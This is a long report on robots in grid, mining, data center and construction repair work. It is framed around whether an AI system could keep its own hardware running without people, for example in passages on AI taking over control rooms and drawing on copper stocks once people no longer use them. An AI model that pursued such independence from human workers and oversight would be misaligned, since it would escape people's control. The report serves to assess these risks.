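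Liang also wants robots that can manage without remote help. Staff seldom visit some isolated substations, so a robot there would have to charge itself, avoid obstacles and get up after a fall. People could teleoperate a single robot that gets stuck, but Liang argues that this becomes impractical with hundreds or thousands of robots. He presents this level of independence as the minimum for the industry, and it is close to what a self-sufficient AI would need. Today's live-line robots meet a much lower standard, since each has a crew standing below.

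Switching could be the first hands-on job that robots do regularly, because it follows written rules and the cabinets don't move. A gas-fired power plant in Sichuan has been preparing two humanoids to switch 6-kilovolt equipment, with regular work due to begin in November 2026, according to *这一川企首批“人形机器人员工”试岗* (刘 and 刘, 2026). Utilities can also fit the switch with a motor and operate it from the control room, which is cheaper.

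### North America, Europe and Japan

Older power-line robots from outside China can do some repairs, but they don't replace the crew. In the 2000s, the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec began using LineScout, a robot that rolls along live transmission wires and climbs past obstacles while a person on the ground controls it. It mainly inspects lines, but it can also make small repairs by tightening bolts and putting a temporary clamp over broken strands of wire. Someone has to get the robot onto the wire first, and it cannot put a fallen wire back up.

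In the United States, the contractor Quanta Services uses a remotely controlled arm for the dangerous job of holding live wires away from a pole or tower. Workers can then replace the structure or its insulators without turning off the line. This is almost the reverse of the Chinese arrangement, in which people prepare the site and the robot makes the joint. The utility National Grid has used Boston Dynamics' Spot to inspect a converter station in Massachusetts, in areas that people cannot enter while the equipment is on.

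In Japan, Kyushu Electric Power and the robot maker Yaskawa began developing two-armed robots to work on live power lines in the 1980s, and the Spanish utility Iberdrola supported a teleoperated one called ROBTET in the 1990s. In 2024 the railway company JR West introduced a robot with a large humanoid torso, mounted on a crane truck, to maintain the equipment above its tracks. An operator in the cab wears a headset and moves the robot's arms, which can work 12 meters up and lift 40 kilograms.

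Machines have been able to do useful work on live wires for more than 30 years, yet people still do most live-line work, probably in part because the robots have been teleoperated. Teleoperation protects workers, but it saves little labor if a skilled operator has to be on site and the robot is slower than a person. The newer Chinese robots are designed to work without an operator controlling each movement. If they can handle unfamiliar poles, that would change the economics more than better arms would.

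Drones have spread faster because they don't need to touch anything. Utilities in North America and Europe use them to photograph insulators and wires, which once required a climber or a helicopter. Drones have also started to help with construction by carrying a light rope from tower to tower, which crews then use to winch the heavy wire into place.

### Inspection or repair

Grid robots are strong evidence against the claim that robot makers ignore infrastructure work. Sixty-four of them entered a contest about substations. Unitree, whose humanoids have mostly gone to researchers and educators, signed a cooperation agreement with China Southern in September 2026. At least one company, Yijiahe, already earns a good part of its income from robots that touch grid equipment. Under its plan, State Grid would spend more on humanoids for live-line work than on robot dogs.

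Robots now in regular use on the grid mostly inspect it. Wang Yongli of North China Electric Power University told Yicai that robots would first replace people in repetitive and dangerous work, and only later in complex and critical work. He expects substation patrols and temperature checks to spread first, because the surroundings are orderly and the results are easy to measure. Yicai names live-line work, complex repairs and sudden faults as the industry's technical dividing line. Some robots are now used commercially to connect branches on live lines, but there is no comparable product for complex repairs or sudden faults.

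The plan is also weaker evidence of commercial demand than its size suggests, because State Grid belongs to the Chinese state, which wants a domestic robot industry. In June 2026 two government bodies told each central state-owned company to choose at least ten settings for training humanoids in real work. A private utility without that instruction might buy the cheap robot dogs but not the 5-million-yuan humanoids.

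The best-developed live-line robots work on distribution lines, but the largest data centers usually take their power from the transmission network. Even if robots for 10-kilovolt lines succeeded fully, they would help keep smaller suppliers running but do little to repair a fallen transmission tower or a failed transformer at a data center's own substation.

### After a storm

Storm repair has none of the order that helps a robot work in a substation. In 2021, Hurricane Ida damaged or destroyed more than 30,000 poles, about 36,000 spans of wire and nearly 6,000 transformers, according to Entergy, Louisiana's main utility. More than 25,000 workers joined the repair. After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group of US utilities, counted at least 50,000 repair workers from 41 states, the District of Columbia and Canada.

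The crews first find the damage, now with help from drones. Next they make sure that any fallen wire is dead, because a customer's generator may be feeding power back into it. They cut away trees, clear the road and pull out the broken pole. Then they drill a hole, set a new pole, hang the transformer and insulators, and raise and tighten the wire. The control room restores power one section at a time, and if another fault appears, the crew looks for it.

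Each step already uses machines, including chainsaws, drilling trucks and cranes, but people operate all of them and decide what to do next. A robot that replaced the crew would have to cross mud and debris, handle long, heavy objects under tension, and improvise when the new part does not match the old one. The live-line robots avoid most of these difficulties because they start with an intact line and a truck parked in the right place.

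Chinese utilities keep large repair crews too. The power company in Guangzhou had 1,753 repair staff and 92 generator trucks on standby for a national games for disabled athletes in December 2025, according to 王, 刘 and 梁 (2025). Guangzhou is in the same province where Guangdong Power Grid flies its 10,000 drones.

Repairing the grid is a critical gap. If AI systems took over the control rooms and every repair crew disappeared, the power might stay on for a while, because engineers usually plan transmission networks to survive the loss of any one major part. But each unrepaired failure would leave the network less able to withstand the next. Storms would bring down lines that nobody could put back up, and a large transformer can weigh more than 200 tonnes and take over a year to replace, even with factories and crews at work. How long a data center kept its grid power would depend heavily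 on the weather and on how many separate lines fed its substation.

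## Mining the raw materials

Every transformer, cable and chip is made from materials that have to be mined. Mining companies have gone further than utilities or chipmakers in running heavy machines without drivers, and thousands of their trucks now drive themselves. Automation has had much less effect on the mechanics who service those trucks and the crews who repair conveyors and mills.

### Where the minerals come from

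Chips, servers and the grid use dozens of minerals, but data centers account for only a small share of demand for most of them. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts that by 2030, data centers will need the equivalent of 2% of total 2024 demand for copper, 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium.

Copper carries current in power lines, transformers and server racks. The world's mines produced about 23 million tonnes in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The largest producers were Chile (5.3 million), the Democratic Republic of Congo (3.2 million) and Peru (2.7 million). One Chilean mine, Escondida, produced 1.35 million tonnes, or 6% of the world total, according to *RANKED* (2026). China mines only 8% of the world's copper but refines almost half.

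Wafer makers melt refined silicon at more than 1,400°C in crucibles made of high-purity quartz. They lower a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull out a solid cylinder, which they saw into wafers. The quartz has to be extremely pure because impurities would leach into the silicon, and each crucible lasts for a single use. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* estimates that roughly 70 to 90% of the quartz for these crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Two companies operate there, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp. CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* describes them as the only ones able to make the best grades economically at scale. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, both stopped work, and Sibelco took about two weeks to restart production.

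China may eventually break this near-monopoly. In April 2025 its government announced more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz reserves in Henan and Xinjiang. But *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) reports that in the first tests this quartz still contained 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 for Spruce Pine's. Factory-grown quartz could also work, but it costs much more.

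Gallium is used in the lasers of optical transceivers and in some power chips. It is a byproduct of extracting other metals, and most of it comes from processing bauxite, the ore of aluminum. China produced 99% of the world's 900 tonnes of raw gallium in 2025, as Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium*.

Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers use mainly in strong magnets, such as those in hard drives and cooling-fan motors. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) puts China's mine output at 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes. The United States produced 51,000, mostly at Mountain Pass in California. China refines an even larger share, more than 90% by the IEA's count.

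### How a truck drives itself

Mines are well suited to driverless vehicles. According to Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), the trucks shuttle between a loading machine and a dump at predictable speeds on private roads. Each truck has precise satellite positioning and a map of the mine's roads, loading areas, dumps and fuel bays. A central computer assigns its route and tracks the other vehicles.

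Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect anything that isn't on the map. Caterpillar's lidar spins 600 times a minute and fires its 64 lasers more than a million times a second. If something is in the way, the truck slows, stops or sounds its horn. Early versions mistook dust for obstacles and stopped nearly 200 times a day, until better software solved the problem.

Loading still involves a person. Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* explains that the shovel operator marks a parking spot on a touch screen, fills the truck and then releases it. The truck takes ore to a crusher or waste rock to a dump.

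Controllers can supervise all this from thousands of kilometers away. The mining company Rio Tinto has an operations center in Perth for its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. One controller there can plan a whole shift for up to eight drills at several mines, according to Rio Tinto's *Automation*. The company's ore trains run without drivers too.

| Fleet | Driverless trucks | Date |
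|---|---|---|
| World | 5,684 | July 2026 |
| China | 3,843 | July 2026 |
| Komatsu, all customers | 1,000 | April 2026 |
| Caterpillar, all customers | 827 | End of 2025 |
| BHP | 360 | July 2025 |
| Rio Tinto | 305 | July 2025 |

The rows overlap because BHP and Rio Tinto buy trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar. The world and China totals come from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) and include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. Growth has been much faster than analysts expected. In 2025, Mining Technology reported a world total of 3,832 and a forecast of close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The industry passed the forecast figure within a year.

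Most of the new trucks are in Chinese coal mines. Zhang (2026) reports that the Chinese company EACON alone was running more than 2,300 by December 2025. Caterpillar wants to triple its 2024 fleet of 690 by 2030, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026). Its fleet grew by 20% in 2025, about the annual rate needed to reach that target.

Driverless trucks do more work mainly because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. Rio Tinto (2018) estimated that each one ran about 700 hours longer in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit. Caterpillar's first customer site reported a 20% gain in productivity. The director of the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia claims the same gain for his 100 electric trucks (China Daily, *Green unmanned mining trucks help Inner Mongolia slash emissions*). Miners typically cite gains of 10 to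 30% (Robarts, 2025, *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*). These figures come from the companies themselves, but mining companies keep buying the trucks, which suggests that the savings are real.

### How many jobs are driving jobs

Komatsu calculates that a truck running around the clock needs five drivers to cover shifts and time off. A driverless fleet needs one controller per shift, however many trucks it has. Yimin used to have about 1,200 drivers for 300 trucks, or four per truck, according to Electrek.

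Even so, drivers are a minority of a mine's workforce. Flanagan counts 13,000 workers at US copper mines and plants, and Johnston counts 670 at US rare-earth mines and mills, but neither separates drivers from mechanics. A rough estimate is possible for Escondida, whose operator, BHP (2026), reports that 33 driverless trucks work in the Escondida Norte pit, which provides 30% of production. At the same rate, the whole mine would need 110 trucks, or 550 drivers at five per truck. BHP has trained more than 5,000 workers in the new technology, so drivers would make up about 11% of a workforce that size. The true share could be higher if the other pit needs more trucks per tonne of copper, or lower if many workers had no such training.

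Mechanics and electricians are a large part of the rest, and driverless trucks probably don't reduce their work by much. Komatsu expects steadier driving to wear parts more slowly and lengthen the time between services, but a truck that runs 700 more hours a year also reaches its next service sooner. Automation also creates technical jobs, and the OECD describes a potential shortage of people trained for them at Rio Tinto's mines. Spence is another BHP copper mine in Chile with an entirely driverless truck fleet. A government official credited the company's training program there with moving 80% of jobs into new roles, according to BHP's *Spence achieves 100% autonomy in its truck fleet* (2024).

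### The work that remains

BHP calls Escondida Norte "fully autonomous", but the evidence it gives is a count of trucks and drills, and people still work around these machines. After accidents involving driverless trucks in 2025, the head of the mine's union, Patricio Tapia, said that workers did other jobs in the area, such as maintaining roads. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chile* also reports BHP's reply that nobody is exposed while material moves in the pit.

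Servicing the trucks is mostly manual. Mechanics drain oil, change filters and brake parts, and use a lifting machine to replace tires that weigh several tonnes. Robots have taken over refueling, one of the simplest parts of the job. The New Zealand company Scott sells a robotic arm that refuels haul trucks, and a station at Yimin swaps the batteries of electric ones in about five minutes. Mining Technology reports that over 98% of these swaps succeed. At 98%, about two would fail each time the fleet of 100 trucks changed batteries, and someone would have to deal with them.

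A long conveyor belt runs over thousands of steel rollers. If a roller's bearing seizes, the roller can overheat or cut the belt. To replace a roller, a crew normally stops the belt, locks off the power, lifts the belt clear and swaps the roller by hand. Drones and four-legged robots can find bad rollers with thermal cameras and microphones. The Australian company Nepean Conveyors has worked on a vehicle-mounted robot that would also replace them, but people still do the replacement at most mines.

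Copper ore then goes through grinding mills, rotating steel drums that can be 12 meters across. Heavy plates called liners protect the inside of the drum and often wear out within a year. To replace them, a crew stops the mill, hammers out the old bolts, carries in each new plate with a large mechanical arm and bolts it into place. The mill can be down for days. RME, another Australian company, sells arms for this work. An operator controls the arms, although RME has been automating some of their movements.

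Automation is further along in loading explosives. On the surface, Rio Tinto's charge trucks calculate how much explosive each drill hole needs and pump it in automatically. Underground, crews traditionally stand at the rock face to load the holes and connect the detonators, beneath rock that the last blast may have loosened. A machine called Avatel, from Orica and Epiroc, lets an operator do this from a protected cab, using wireless detonators. Its first commercial customer was the Kittilä gold mine in Finland.

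To support a tunnel roof, miners drill holes, anchor steel bolts in them, hang wire mesh and often spray concrete. Epiroc and Sandvik sell machines that drill the holes and place the bolts while the operator sits in a cab. The method for clearing a blockage depends on what is stuck. An operator in a control room can often use a hydraulic hammer on a fixed arm to break a boulder stuck in a crusher, but wet clay packed into a chute usually needs a crew with bars and hoses.

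Most of these machines move workers out of danger but don't replace them, as with live-line robots on the grid. Mining is probably the clearest case of companies automating the operation of machines and leaving repair to people. Trucks, trains and drills can run with a few supervisors, and drones have taken over part of inspection. For example, Rio Tinto's drones can spot overheating equipment, and the company then notifies its maintenance teams. Workers doing scheduled maintenance have powered tools and a few robots for single steps, but no deployed robot does general unplanned repair.

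This remaining work can limit output more than driving does. US production of refined copper fell by about 9% in 2025. Flanagan attributes the fall to planned maintenance at the country's two primary smelters, which melt copper out of ore, so more driverless trucks would not have helped.

Accidents take far longer to fix. In 2025 a deadly landslide released 800,000 tonnes of mud at Grasberg in Indonesia, the world's second-largest copper mine, and its operator doesn't expect full capacity again until early 2028. Ground movement the same year flooded Kamoa-Kakula, an underground mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The operator halted work for three weeks, but said in April 2026 that repairs and new tunnels would limit ore deliveries for another 18 to 24 months. Repair crews have to pump out water, make the ground safe and rebuild access through tunnels that may no longer match the plans.

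### Why the most automated mines are big open pits

Automation is still concentrated in a few mines. Robarts reports that in late 2025, only 4.2% of trucks, loaders and drills were driverless, ready for driverless use or remotely operated. Almost 300 mines had at least one of these machines, but ten mines had 30% of them. Satellite signals reach trucks in open pits but not in tunnels. A large mine can also spread the cost of a radio network and control room over dozens of trucks that run day and night, while the return for a small mine is uncertain.

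Self-driving trucks are becoming practical at smaller sites. Caterpillar's trucks hauled a million tons in less than a year at a Virginia quarry, according to the company's *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise* (2026). The Escondida Norte mine still moves as much in about three days. For underground mines, Caterpillar sells loaders that can drive and dump by themselves while one operator supervises several.

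Chinese coal mines fit the pattern best. People's Daily (2026) reports that China has just over 350 open-pit coal mines, which make up about 8% of its coal mines but produce a quarter of its coal. The government aims for machines to take over at least 30% of dangerous and heavy coal-mining posts by 2026, so the trucks are partly a response to policy. They matter to AI mainly because coal generates much of China's electricity.

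Commercial mining robots are a worse fit for the minerals in the hardware itself. Copper comes closest, with driverless fleets at Escondida, Spence and, according to Pitts (2026), the Bagdad mine in Arizona. But Chile, the largest copper producer, had only 208 driverless trucks in July 2025, half as many as the Baishihu coal mine in China. Three of the ten largest copper mines (Grasberg, Kamoa-Kakula and KGHM's operations in Poland) are mainly underground and produced a quarter of the ten mines' output in 2025.

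Trucks matter much less for quartz and gallium. The United States produces roughly 100,000 tonnes of high-purity quartz a year, while Escondida Norte moves over 350,000 tonnes of material a day. Most of the work at Spruce Pine is crushing, washing, sorting and chemically purifying the rock. The world's yearly output of raw gallium would fill a 290-tonne Komatsu truck about three times. Automating gallium production would mean automating the refineries that recover it, where people have to maintain pumps, tanks and pipes.

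Rare earths come from very different kinds of mines. Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia is a huge open pit where the owner has tried driverless trucks. In Myanmar, which produced about 22,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, workers pump chemicals into hillsides and collect the metals from the liquid that drains out. Much of the world's tantalum, which electronics makers use in capacitors, comes from eastern Congo, where many miners dig with hand tools. The small, scattered sites in Myanmar and Congo are a poor market for robot makers, and machines from the Pilbara would not suit them.

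Repair in mines and their processing plants is therefore a critical gap, though one of the slowest to affect computing. If every mineworker left, deliveries would stop almost at once wherever people operate the shovels. Elsewhere, deliveries would probably stop within weeks or months, as trucks broke down and belts and liners wore out. Stocks could still supply some new data centers. US producers, users and metal exchanges held 450,000 tonnes of refined copper at the end of 2025, close to the 512,000 tonnes that the IEA expects data centers to need in 2030. Scrap already provides about 30% of the US copper supply.

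An AI that no longer had to supply copper for people's houses and cars could meet its needs from stocks and scrap for years, even after reserving some for the grid. It would also need far fewer mines, since the driverless pit at Escondida alone produces about 400,000 tonnes of copper a year. Quartz would be a more pressing problem, because wafer makers continually use up quartz crucibles and most of the quartz for them comes from one small town.

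## Electrical, cooling and power-plant work

Robots do almost none of the repairs on the equipment that powers and cools servers. These repairs are among the most urgent in the AI production stack, because computing might last less than a minute after a coolant pump stopped, while it could continue for years after a mine closed. Companies do buy robots to help build data centers and power plants, mostly for early, repetitive jobs such as digging, drilling and setting solar panels.

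### How quickly a failure stops computing

Many new AI servers are liquid-cooled. Coolant runs through a metal plate on each chip and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers. The unit transfers the heat to the building's chillers, as Schulz and Ye (2026) explain in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*. This system can cool racks that draw more than 200 kilowatts.

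Ride-through time is how long computing continues after cooling fails. Davis and Bizo (2023) write in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* that it is usually much shorter with liquid cooling than with air cooling. According to Vertiv, which sells cooling and backup power equipment, a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit less than a second after the pumps lose power, and it then shuts down to prevent damage. An older experimental study, *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, found that a cooling failure could shut down a whole data center in under a minute.

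Operators therefore install spare pumps that take over automatically (ICT Today, 2025). Electrical power has similar backups. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) explains that batteries take over immediately when the grid fails and generators start within seconds. Equinix also claims its generators can run a site for days or even weeks, but most sites store only a few days of fuel, so running for weeks would presumably require fuel deliveries.

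Backup power systems can fail too. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) names power as the leading cause of data center outages that have a real impact. Most of these power failures involve generators, battery systems called uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), or the transfer switches that move a site from one power source to another. In a 2025 survey, half of operators reported an outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020.

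Donnellan and colleagues identify human error as a factor in nine out of ten outages. A site without staff would avoid some of those errors, but it would have nobody to replace a pump that wore out.

### Servicing and repair

| Equipment | Scheduled maintenance | Typical unplanned repair | If it fails and no backup takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers) and UPS | Test breakers, look for hot joints, replace old batteries | Replace a burnt breaker or failed power module | The servers it feeds stop at once |
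| Pumps and coolant loops | Test the coolant, change filters, inspect hoses | Replace a pump, seal a leak | Seconds to a minute |
| Chillers | Clean the tubes, check refrigerant and oil | Replace a compressor, fix a refrigerant leak | Usually minutes, longer with tanks of chilled water |
| Backup generators | Test-run the engine, change oil and filters | Replace a starter battery or fuel pump | No effect until the grid fails, then minutes |
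| Gas turbines | Inspect the hot parts, overhaul every few years | Replace cracked blades or burners | No effect if the grid or another turbine can cover |
| Solar and wind farms | Cut vegetation, grease bearings, tighten bolts | Replace an inverter, blade or gearbox | Little effect, since each unit is small |

Some scheduled jobs, such as coolant checks, are easy to neglect. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends checking coolant regularly, and ICT Today warns that impurities can clog the plates that cool the chips. A chip can overheat if its plate is clogged, even if every pump is working.

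Gas turbines need the heaviest servicing. Operators of large turbines commonly inspect the combustion section after about 8,000 hours of operation, the hot blades behind it after 24,000, and the whole machine after 48,000. For a turbine running continuously, those intervals are about 11 months, 2.7 years and 5.5 years. For a major overhaul, a crew lifts off the casing with a crane, removes the blades, repairs or replaces them and realigns the machine, which can take weeks.

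Maintaining and repairing this equipment is a critical gap in commercial robotics. Spare equipment might let a well-built site run without staff for months if the grid stayed up, but each failure would use up a spare, and the next failure might stop the servers. Some AI sites would have less time. Donnellan and colleagues report that developers built some large training sites quickly and with relatively little backup, copying cryptocurrency mines.

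### The shortage of skilled workers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has estimated how many more skilled tradespeople the United States will need for AI by 2030. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* gives three scenarios:

- about 63,000 extra workers if AI investment peaks early, as in the dot-com boom;
- more than 100,000 if AI spreads like the personal computer;
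- about 140,000 if it transforms the economy as electrification did.

CSIS calls these figures sensitivity tests rather than predictions. They are in addition to normal growth in the trades, which are already short of workers. Entrepreneur cites an estimate that the US construction industry as a whole needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026.

The scenarios depend on how much labor it takes to build each megawatt. CSIS assumes about five person-years for a megawatt of data center capacity and six for a megawatt of power generation. A one-gigawatt data center with its own new power plant of the same size would therefore take about 11,000 person-years to build. The data center alone would need 1.8 million hours of electricians' work, or about 900 electricians working full-time for a year.

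Data centers employ far fewer people once they open. ITPro's *Meta is launching a trades academy to bolster AI infrastructure build-outs* cites a Meta project that needs 1,800 workers for construction but only 100 for operation. Fortune (2026) gives a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical data center. The shortage is therefore mainly of builders, and a company that wants to relieve it will look first for robots that build.

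Meta is training workers as well as testing robots. In June 2026 it announced America's Workforce Academy, a free program that guarantees every graduate a job. *America's Workforce Academy* (Meta, 2026) puts the first year's investment at $115 million and lists Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas as the pilot states. An earlier Meta course in fiber installation drew 35,000 applications in a week.

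The course is much too short to produce an electrician. Meta (2026) announced in August that the first class had graduated after four weeks, whereas CSIS puts an electrician's apprenticeship at four to five years. The announcement names two tracks, fiber technician and general construction. Graduates could pull cable or assist a skilled crew, but they would not be ready to repair switchgear alone.

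One of the first graduates, a former data center custodian from Iowa, was going home to become a fiber technician at a Meta data center. Meta is also testing robots in Iowa to swap network cables, but it still seems to expect to need people for this work for some time.

### Robots that build

Small machines that repeat one task, such as layout robots, have had the most success on construction sites, although Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, sees this beginning to change. Layout robots print the building plan at full size on the floor so that workers know where to put walls and equipment. Dusty Robotics and Rugged Robotics make them (Fortune, 2024).

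The robot most clearly aimed at data centers drills holes in concrete floors. DEWALT, a tool brand, began selling it in July 2026 after a year-long pilot with a large technology company. DEWALT's owner, Stanley Black & Decker, claims in its announcement *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026) that the robot drilled more than 230,000 holes at up to ten times the usual speed and with 99.97% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of holes within tolerance, about 70 fell outside it. The company also claims that the robot saved a total of 190 weeks across 26 construction phases, or about seven weeks per phase. People still install the anchors, racks, pipes and cable supports that the holes are for.

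Robotic earthmoving is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics began running excavators without an operator in the cab on projects in Texas and Nevada. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) describes mostly rough digging ahead of more detailed work. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine requests help if it gets stuck. The article names three sites, including a water treatment plant, and describes none of them as a data center.

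Bedrock's machines had earlier moved 65,000 cubic yards of earth on a project in the Southwest, according to ENR. Eric Cylwik of the contractor Sundt said the work was nearly the same task for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and that automating it freed operators for harder work. Investors expect a large market. Thibault's *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding* (2026) reports that an October funding round valued the company at $4.1 billion.

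Solar farms have gone further in using robots, and some of these farms will help power AI. At a Louisiana site meant to help supply Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project, ten machines from Built Robotics drive nearly 1,000 steel piles a day. Ticong (2026), in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, reports that the machines do more than half of the pile driving, including in the swampiest areas. Workers fuel, supply and monitor the machines. Built's chief executive estimates that a conventional crew would need three to four times as many people for the same output.

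A robot from Maximo, a company that grew out of the US utility AES, does the next job, which is to take a solar panel out of its box, lift it onto the mount and attach it. Panels weigh 34 to 45 kilograms, so the robot spares workers a full day of heavy lifting. PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that four Maximo robots installed 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, a one-gigawatt solar project in California. The company says the robots placed more than one panel a minute and crews installed up to 24 per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. Those figures would imply that two or three people worked with each robot.

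Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes these workers as skilled union technicians. An earlier version of the robot also needed a tractor to tow it along the row, according to The Robot Report. Maximo charges per panel installed, so builders can use the robots without buying them.

Large contractors have started to agree to use such machines. Blattner, owned by the grid contractor Quanta Services, plans to use dozens of Built's robots over three years (RoboticsTomorrow, *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction*, 2025). In November 2026, MasTec announced that it would use systems from the startup Gritt across its solar sites (Thibault, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*, 2026).

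All of these robots help increase the supply of computing or electricity rather than keep existing equipment running, so they would be of little use to an AI whose chillers had started to fail.

### Robots that maintain power plants

Some of the few commercial robots that do repairs work on wind turbines. Rain and grit wear away the front edge of the blades, which reduces the turbine's output. Technicians traditionally hang from ropes to sand the damage, fill it and apply a new coating. Aerones of Latvia and Rope Robotics of Denmark have built robots that do this while hanging from the turbine on cables. A crew still has to drive to the site, stop the turbine, hoist the robot and control or supervise it. The robots repair surface damage. A deep structural crack usually still needs a specialist, and a failed gearbox needs a crane.

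Crawlers handle more of the inspection. Some drive inside wind turbine blades, where the space becomes too narrow for a person. In large power-plant generators, thin crawlers can carry cameras and sensors into the gap between the spinning rotor and its housing, so a crew may not have to pull out the rotor, which weighs dozens of tonnes. Gecko Robotics makes magnetic robots that climb boiler walls and measure their thickness with ultrasound. If a robot finds a defect, people still have to decide what to do and make the repair.

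Solar farms may get maintenance robots next. PV Tech reported in March 2026 that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had completed trials of autonomous robots for maintaining large solar farms.

### Why pipes and cables are harder

A concrete floor suits a drilling robot because it is flat, mostly empty and mapped in a digital plan. Each hole has coordinates, and the robot can check the hole's position and depth immediately. Installing solar panels also suits robots because it involves placing the same kind of panel on the same kind of mount thousands of times.

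Pipes and cables go in later, when the building is much more crowded. An electrician may have to pull a thick cable through an overhead tray, bend it around a duct that is not where the drawing shows it, cut it to length and bolt it down to a specified torque. A pipefitter has to align two heavy sections, join them and test the joint for leaks. Small errors add up along the route, so a worker often has to adjust one piece to fit where the previous one ended. Many joints are overhead or behind other equipment.

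A robot's camera can see a misplaced hole, but a loose electrical joint may look fine and overheat months later. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) recommends preparing buildings with suitable clearances, visual markers, good lighting and consistent layouts to make such work easier for robots.

A robot that could install pipes in a new building would still need more skills to repair them. Before replacing a leaking valve, a technician has to find the leak, isolate that part of the loop, drain it and keep the neighboring servers cool. The bolts may have corroded, and the new valve may differ slightly from the old one.

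### Moving the work into a factory

Builders can avoid some of the difficult work on site by ordering large sections ready-made. Schneider Electric and Vertiv, among others, sell power modules with the switchgear, UPS and batteries already wired together in a container or on a steel frame. Cooling modules combine pumps, heat exchangers, filters and pipes in the same way. Factory workers assemble and test both kinds of module before trucks deliver them. On site, a crew prepares the foundation, lifts each module into place, connects it to the building's pipes and cables, and tests the whole system.

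Factory assembly makes robots more practical because parts can arrive in known positions and the same joint recurs across modules. The Robot Report notes that Tate, a supplier of data center equipment, has deployed 58 welding robots across several facilities. Solar builders are trying a similar approach. MIT News describes a portable factory from Charge Robotics that assembles panels and mounts into 12-meter sections, which a robotic vehicle carries into the field. The system automates all the mechanical installation except pile driving, but workers still have to make the electrical connections.

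Modules help less with maintenance. Their pumps still wear out and their breakers still fail, and a tightly packed module may leave a technician less room to work. In principle, an operator could replace a whole module and send the broken one back to a factory, much as data centers already do with server trays. But a module can be the size of a truck, and replacing it would mean shutting off and disconnecting everything it serves. Spares would also be hard to get. Donnellan and colleagues describe a global shortage of generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS systems. Some owners have turned to used equipment or unproven suppliers, which Donnellan and colleagues believe has already contributed to several failures.

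## Why robot makers choose some tasks and not others

Companies have bought robots by the thousand to carry goods, drive trucks and drill holes, but hardly any to repair the equipment that AI runs on. Repairs are valuable, since a failed coolant pump costs its owner far more than a parcel in the wrong bin. Two short formulas explain much of how robot makers choose tasks. One estimates how much labor a robot could save, and the other estimates how reliable the robot must be before it makes money.

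### How much labor a robot could save

For a robot that does one task, the formula is:

yearly labor saving = N × w × s × a

Automating a task saves N × w × s × a in labor costs per year, where N is the number of workers in the occupation, w is the annual cost of each worker, s is the share of their time spent on the task, and a is the share of the task that the robot completes unaided. A robot maker weighs this saving against the cost of development, which is much the same whether it sells ten robots or ten thousand.

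N and w in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers the United States in May 2025. The other inputs are invented. Every row uses 20% for s and 50% for a, so the results differ only because of headcount and pay. The last column is based on three assumptions: development costs $1 billion, every employer adopts the robot, and the maker keeps a fifth of the saving after paying to build the machines.

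| Occupation | Workers | Mean yearly pay | Yearly saving | Time to earn back $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand laborers and freight, stock and material movers | 2,950,280 | $42,260 | $12.5 billion | 5 months |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,833,810 | $39,540 | $11.2 billion | 5 months |
| Power-line installers and repairers | 131,070 | $91,970 | $1.2 billion | 4 years |
| Semiconductor processing technicians | 31,460 | $60,180 | $190 million | 26 years |

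A line repairer earns more than twice as much as a material mover, but there are 22 material movers for every line repairer and 94 for every chip technician. Employers therefore spend far more on material movers in total. Headcount also outweighs pay across much of the US economy, where eight of the ten largest occupations pay below-average wages. A company that looks for the work with the highest total wages will usually end up automating low-paid jobs.

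The first two rows overstate the warehouse market because they include people who work in shops and other places. Even if only a quarter of the material movers worked in warehouses, their total pay would be 2.6 times that of all line repairers. The figures also exclude overtime and benefits, which probably understates the cost of line crews more than that of the other groups, since storms bring a lot of overtime.

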